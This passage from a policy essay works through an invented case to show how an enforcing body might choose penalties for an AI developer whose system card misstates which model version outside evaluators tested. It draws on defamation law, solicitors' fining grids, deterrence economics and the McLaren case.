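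*Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) is encouraging for people who rate products. In 1970 the magazine *Consumer Reports* wrote that the sound of instruments played through a pair of Bose loudspeakers tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers and ruled for Bose. The Supreme Court sided with the magazine because a badly chosen phrase did not prove that the reviewer had knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood. But that ruling came 14 years after the review, and a small watchdog group might have run out of money by then.

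Critics can lower the risk of a defamation suit by publishing their evidence along with their conclusion. "The experts tested an earlier version, so we think the system card is misleading" gives readers the facts and an opinion about them. "The developer lied" implies that the critic knows what its managers were thinking. Calling that an opinion might not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a false fact.

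Legislators have more protection, though only for their official work. Members of Congress can't be sued for what they say in a hearing, but in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a senator could be sued for newsletters and press releases that mocked a scientist's research as a waste of public money.

In many states, courts can dismiss weak lawsuits over public debate at an early stage, and California makes the losing company pay the critic's legal fees. Companies may therefore sue over something other than the criticism itself. After the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported on hateful posts on the social network X, X sued the group in 2023, mainly over how it had collected the data. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. An AI watchdog should therefore check the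 developer's terms of use before testing a model.

English law protects critics less. A company that sues must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, but a critic who defends the statement as true must prove that it is. The critic may instead argue that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, which is easier if it asked the developer for comment and printed the reply. Even if the software firm tells only its own customers in England that the experts saw an earlier version, it should keep the document that proves this.

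## Choosing and sizing a penalty in a worked case

The draft rule forbids AI developers from giving misleading accounts of safety testing but leaves open how severely to punish violations. An invented case, separate from the running example, shows how an enforcing body could decide.

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue writes in a system card that outside evaluators tested its new model before release, but they actually tested an earlier version. The evaluators were checking whether the model could help thieves break into small businesses' payroll systems. Such thefts could cost the victims tens of millions of dollars, but SB 53 counts property damage only above $1 billion. The developer's safety framework does not mention the test, so the ban on misstating compliance with a framework does not apply either.

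The authorities find no buyer who relied on the claim, conclude that it was not material to consumers, and close the case. Another regulator might have continued. The FTC, for example, does not have to prove that anyone relied on a statement. But the developer has signed a conduct code that contains the draft rule, which protects every reader of a claim. One reader, a government agency that advises small businesses on security, planned to use its limited testing time on other models because of the claim.

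Developers face pressure to skip a retest. OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that the company insisted it still prioritised safety, partly by testing "near final" models. Developers often change a model until shortly before release, so testing the final version delays the release. In the invented case, a retest would have taken four weeks, and each week of delay would have cost $10 million.

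### One complaint, two sets of facts

Someone complains to the enforcing body. Its examiner compares the version label in the system card with the developer's test log, finds that the evaluators had a different version, and asks for an explanation. The right penalty depends on what the examiner learns next.

Suppose the claim was an honest error. Because of a software fault, the evaluators received the earlier version labeled as the final one, and two employees had checked that label before approving the claim. An evaluator noticed the problem soon after the release and told the developer and the enforcing body. Within five days of hearing about it, the developer put a correction at the top of the system card and sent it to the agency, which still had time to change its plans.

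Now suppose the error was known. A week before the release, the executive responsible for safety sign-off learned that the evaluators had the wrong version. He refused to wait for a retest and approved the claim. The claim stayed online for three months, until an employee sent the executive's emails to the enforcing body. The developer admitted the breach only after the examiner asked for its records.

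### Scoring the two versions

The SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, publishes a scoring grid for fines. The nature of the conduct scores 3 if it was intentional, reckless or grossly negligent, continued after the person knew it was improper, or formed part of a pattern, and 1 otherwise. Its impact scores 2, 4 or 6. The total sets the range for the fine, as a percentage of the firm's annual turnover. The regulator can then reduce the fine by up to 40% for admitting the misconduct early, repairing the harm and cooperating. Finally, it checks that the fine removes any profit from the misconduct.

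| Factor | Honest error | Known error |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Low: the agency could still change its plans | Medium: the agency left the model unexamined for three months, though no theft is known |
| State of mind | Honest, after a reasonable check | Deliberate |
| Correction | Complete within five days | None for three months |
| Past record | No earlier findings | No earlier findings |
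| Score on the solicitors' grid | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Range on that grid, before reductions | 0.2–0.3% of turnover ($40–60 million) | 1.6–3.2% of turnover ($320–640 million) |

The enforcing body should not copy these sums. The SRA designed its percentages for the turnover of law firms in England and Wales, and it uses the grid only after deciding that a fine is appropriate. A $40 million fine would be far out of proportion to an honest error corrected in five days.

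The sums also depend heavily on judgment. If the examiner rated the impact of the known error as low instead of medium, the range would fall to $80–240 million. When the SRA consulted on new scores for nature and impact, the tribunal that hears serious cases against solicitors predicted that they would "add a layer of complexity" (Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *SDT Consultation Response* (2024)). The SRA's chief executive has conceded that its draft guidance was too prescriptive, according to Legal Futures' *SRA to revise fining guidance on economic crime and drink driving*. Scores are still useful for making a panel explain why it treated two cases differently, but the panel has to choose the penalty itself.

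The developer's clean record should make little difference. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the UK's data protection regulator has counted earlier breaches against companies but has not accepted a clean record as a reason to reduce a fine. Following the rules is the minimum the regulator expects. A clean record may also mean only that nobody investigated. An earlier finding about version labels would matter much more, because it would make the honest error look careless.

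### The penalty for the honest error

The enforcing body should publish a short finding that records the error and the correction, without a reprimand or a charge. The examiner should also check the version labels in the developer's next system card before the developer publishes it. The UK government's *Common Sanctions Guidance* for insolvency practitioners similarly says that innocent mistakes are not generally misconduct.

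The next milder option is to close the case with a private letter. That would spare the developer some embarrassment, but other developers would not learn about the software fault, which they might share. The enforcing body would also find it harder to show a pattern if the same thing happened again.

A public reprimand, the next harsher option, would imply that the developer had behaved badly, even though it had checked the claim beforehand and corrected it quickly. Other developers might conclude that admitting a mistake brings the same punishment as hiding it.

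Some work in economics supports not fining a first offence and monitoring the offender more closely afterwards. Garvie and Keeler (1994) describe a model by Winston Harrington in which a first offence carries no fine but puts the offender in a group that faces more monitoring and the maximum fine for later offences. The enforcing body could adopt the extra monitoring but should not adopt the automatic maximum fine, because a second honest error would not deserve it.

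### What would deter the known error

The executive's false claim saved the developer a delay worth $40 million. As in Coffee's argument about corporate fines, the claim is profitable on average unless the penalty exceeds G ÷ p, where G is the gain and p is the chance of detection. That threshold is $200 million if p is 1 in 5 and $80 million if p is 1 in 2.

The usual formula in economics, given in *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell 2008), divides the harm rather than the gain by the chance of detection, so that people commit a harmful act only if they gain more than others lose. That makes sense for useful activities that sometimes cause damage, such as driving. But a false claim about testing has no comparable value to protect, and its harm is hard to measure before anyone has lost money, so the gain is a better starting point. If the harm is clearly larger than the gain,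 the enforcing body should use the harm.

The $40 million is also an upper limit on what the developer gained by lying. It could have released the model on time if it had admitted that the evaluators saw an earlier version. If that admission would have cost it only $5 million in sales, the lie gained it only $5 million. The developer has an incentive to argue for the lower figure, but outsiders can estimate the cost of a four-week delay much more easily than the sales lost to an admission.

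The required penalty is smaller if the developer also loses its gain when it is caught. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models how audits affect honest reporting, covers this case. Ignoring the costs of preparing the reports, the further loss L must be at least G × (1 − p) ÷ p. That is $160 million if the chance of detection is 1 in 5, and $40 million if it is 1 in 2. The developer's total loss is the same as before because it also gives up the original $40 million.

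Nobody knows how often misleading system cards are detected. The nearest evidence comes from company fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, whose collapse led others to examine those companies more closely. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and they describe their estimate of hidden fraud as a lower bound. At a detection rate of one third, the penalty would have to exceed $120 million. The real rate may be lower, and it could be lower still in AI, where outsiders rarely see test records.

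Raising the chance of detection from 1 in 5 to 1 in 2 cuts the necessary penalty by $120 million. Better detection is probably cheaper and fairer than a huge fine. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), a study of large US companies, found that employees, the media and industry regulators were important in exposing fraud, and that access to information or a financial reward made people more likely to report it. This supports giving the enforcing body an examiner and a confidential reporting channel for staff.

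Simply raising the penalty may backfire. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* presents a theoretical model in which harsher punishment can reduce deterrence by narrowing the range of monitoring that an enforcer can sustain. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that people regard a very high penalty for a minor act as unfair. Many would object to a $200 million fine for one misleading sentence that cost nobody any money.

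### Caps and the counting of violations

Two statutory maximums show how much these choices matter, although neither statute applies to this case. SB 53's cap of $1 million is 0.005% of the developer's revenue. Even if detection were certain, the developer would be $39 million better off after paying it. The EU AI Act's cap of 3% of revenue is $600 million, which would deter the developer from pursuing a $40 million gain as long as the chance of detection was better than 1 in 15.

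A cap sets only the maximum, so a regulator also needs a way to choose a penalty below it. According to JD Supra, the UK's data protection regulator starts at up to 10% of the maximum for the least serious breaches, 10–20% for medium ones and 20–100% for the most serious, then adjusts for turnover. If a regulator using these bands put the known error in the top one under a 3% cap, the starting point would be between $120 million and $600 million, a range that includes the $200 million figure.

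How a court counts violations matters as much here as in California's suit against OpenAI. At $2,500 a violation, the developer would owe $2,500 for one false sentence in one system card. If the court counts each of 10,000 customers who received the card as a separate violation, the total is $25 million, still less than the developer saved. The total would pass $200 million only with more than 80,000 customers. The number of customers is a poor measure of guilt, because the executive made the same decision however many there were.

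California's courts have faced this problem. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)*, a 1979 case about newspaper adverts, an appeals court refused to base the count on a newspaper's whole circulation, partly because the penalty could have exceeded $2.5 billion. Later courts have accepted wider counts when a company aimed its material at a particular group. In a case about misleading information on pelvic mesh implants, a trial court counted 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, according to Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*. At $1,250 each, the penalty came to nearly $344 million. An appeals court reduced it to about $302 million but approved the general method of counting each communication.

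A conduct code should count one false claim as one breach, however many people read it. The number of readers can still affect how serious the breach is.

### Why a voluntary body could not collect $200 million

Few developers would sign a contract that exposed them to a $200 million charge, and one that signed could refuse to pay. The enforcing body could sue, but American courts often refuse to enforce contract terms meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for it. The British drug industry's charges are a few thousand pounds, which suggests how much members will accept.

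Motor racing is an exception. In 2007 Formula One's governing body, the FIA, punished the McLaren team for using secret technical documents from its rival Ferrari, according to DW (2007). The FIA took away the team's points in the constructors' championship and fined it $100 million, less the income the team lost with those points (FIA, 2007). McLaren also had to get its next car cleared before racing in 2008 (Motor Authority, 2007).

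The FIA could collect its fine from McLaren because it controls entry to a championship that McLaren badly wanted to stay in, whereas an AI developer can leave a code of conduct. Developers could deposit money with the enforcing body when they joined, so that it would already hold the money for any penalty. But a deposit large enough to deter the known error would be a strong reason not to join.

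The condition on McLaren's next car is easier to copy than the fine. An AI body has four main substitutes for money:

- An outside retest, paid for by the developer, gives readers the information that the original claim led them to expect.
- A delayed release takes back the time that the developer saved.
- A correction as prominent as the claim reaches the same readers, which a note at the bottom of a web page does not.
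- Removing a named executive from safety sign-off stops the person who approved the false claim from approving the next one.

Removal has an advantage when detection is unlikely. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a penalty meant to keep someone out of a position where they can do harm does not have to rise as the chance of detection falls. The enforcing body only has to decide how long the executive would be a risk in the job. It can easily check compliance by looking at who signs the next system card.

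### The penalty for the known error

The enforcing body should publish a reprimand and order an outside retest of the model on sale. The correction should appear at the top of the system card for three months, which is how long the false claim was up, and the developer should send it directly to the agency. The executive should lose his role in safety sign-off for two years. The developer should not release either of its next two major models until outside evaluators have tested the final version.

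If each of those tests takes four weeks, the two delays will cost the developer about $80 million. That equals the break-even figure when the chance of detection is 1 in 2, and the reprimand and the retest should push the total above it. If the chance is only 1 in 5, the condition would have to cover more than five releases. So the package is likely to deter developers only if the enforcing body also checks system cards routinely.

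*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes audits of AI research done by AI systems, offers a useful model for such a delay. If a piece of work fails its audit, restrictions apply until someone verifies that the organisation has fixed the problem, and they normally stay in force during an appeal. An AI code would need a similar rule for appeals, or the developer could file one and release both models before anyone heard the case. The appeal would have to be quick, because a developer that won could not recover the lost weeks.

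Delay also carries more antitrust risk than the rest of the package, so an independent panel should order it, and the delay should end as soon as the evaluators report, whatever they find.

A milder package would include the reprimand, the correction and the retest, but not the delays or the executive's removal. It would correct the public record, but the developer would keep most of the $40 million, and the executive who knowingly approved a false claim would still be in a position to approve another.

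The next harsher penalty would be suspension from the code. It would attract more attention but would not improve the next test. This is also the first finding against the developer, and nobody is known to have lost money. The enforcing body should reserve suspension for a developer that defies the order, for example by releasing a model before the evaluators have finished. If it used its strongest sanction at once, the developer would have little left to lose by refusing to cooperate.

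### How harsh penalties can reduce disclosure

Developers decide both how much to publish and whether to tell the truth. In 2025, City AM reported, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo complained that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do. State laws have since changed this for catastrophic risks, but the developer in this case could lawfully have published nothing about payroll theft.

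Suppose an honest developer sees a 2% chance that a panel will wrongly find a detailed claim deceptive. With a $200 million penalty, publishing the claim has an expected cost of $4 million. If the developer values publishing it at less than that, it will leave the claim out, and readers will lose accurate information. Polinsky and Shavell argue more generally that mistaken findings discourage people from taking part in useful activities.

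According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), Johnson & Johnson made a related argument about the pelvic mesh penalty, claiming that the threat of massive penalties pushes companies into settlements and discourages protected speech, especially in the sciences. California replied that the trial court had imposed only $1,250 for each violation. That reply doesn't fully answer the argument, because a company worries about the total. But Johnson & Johnson's argument was weak in that case, since the trial court had found that some of the company's statements were literally false.

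The best protection for honest developers is to reserve severe penalties for claims that someone knew were false, because a developer can then avoid those penalties by telling the truth as it understands it. The draft rule also protects accurate accounts of embarrassing results, which should help.

### Leniency for developers that correct themselves

The case for waiving fines under the model correction duty also applies to a conduct code. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "safe harbor" arrangements, in which an organisation that finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity. They exclude bad faith and certain serious cases.

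The reduction for self-reporting may have to be larger than regulators usually offer. A developer that faces a 1-in-5 chance of a $200 million penalty loses $40 million on average by staying silent. If it reports itself and receives the solicitors' maximum reduction of 40%, it pays $120 million, so it would do better to keep quiet. The reduction must exceed 1 − p, where p is the chance of detection. That is 80% when the chance is 1 in 5 and 50% when it is 1 in 2. The UK's financial sanctions office offers up to 30% for voluntary disclosure and cooperation, according to LexisNexis' *OFSI updates financial sanctions enforcement guidance with new penalty schemes*. On this reasoning, that would be enough only if the chance of detection was above 70%.

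Polinsky and Shavell recommend setting the penalty for offenders who report themselves just below the average penalty they would face if they stayed silent. Offenders then prefer to report themselves, but breaking the rule becomes hardly any more attractive. The enforcing body also saves the cost of an investigation, and readers get the correction sooner.

A developer could plan to exploit this leniency. A safety claim probably has the most influence in the week of a launch, so a developer could publish a false one, win customers and correct it on the fifth day. The honest error deserves no penalty because nobody knew about it, not just because it was corrected quickly. If the executive had known and then confessed on the fifth day, the developer should still have to wait for an outside test before its next release. The wait would cost about $40 million, the same as the average cost of staying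 silent with a 1-in-2 chance of a two-release delay. Dropping the public reprimand for developers that confess would then make confession the better choice.

Employees may need leniency as well. In the McLaren case, the FIA gave the team's drivers immunity in return for evidence and let them keep their championship points. An AI body could promise the same to a tester who helped prepare a false claim but handed over the emails that exposed it. The promise should not cover the executive who ordered the claim, or he could escape punishment by blaming his staff first.
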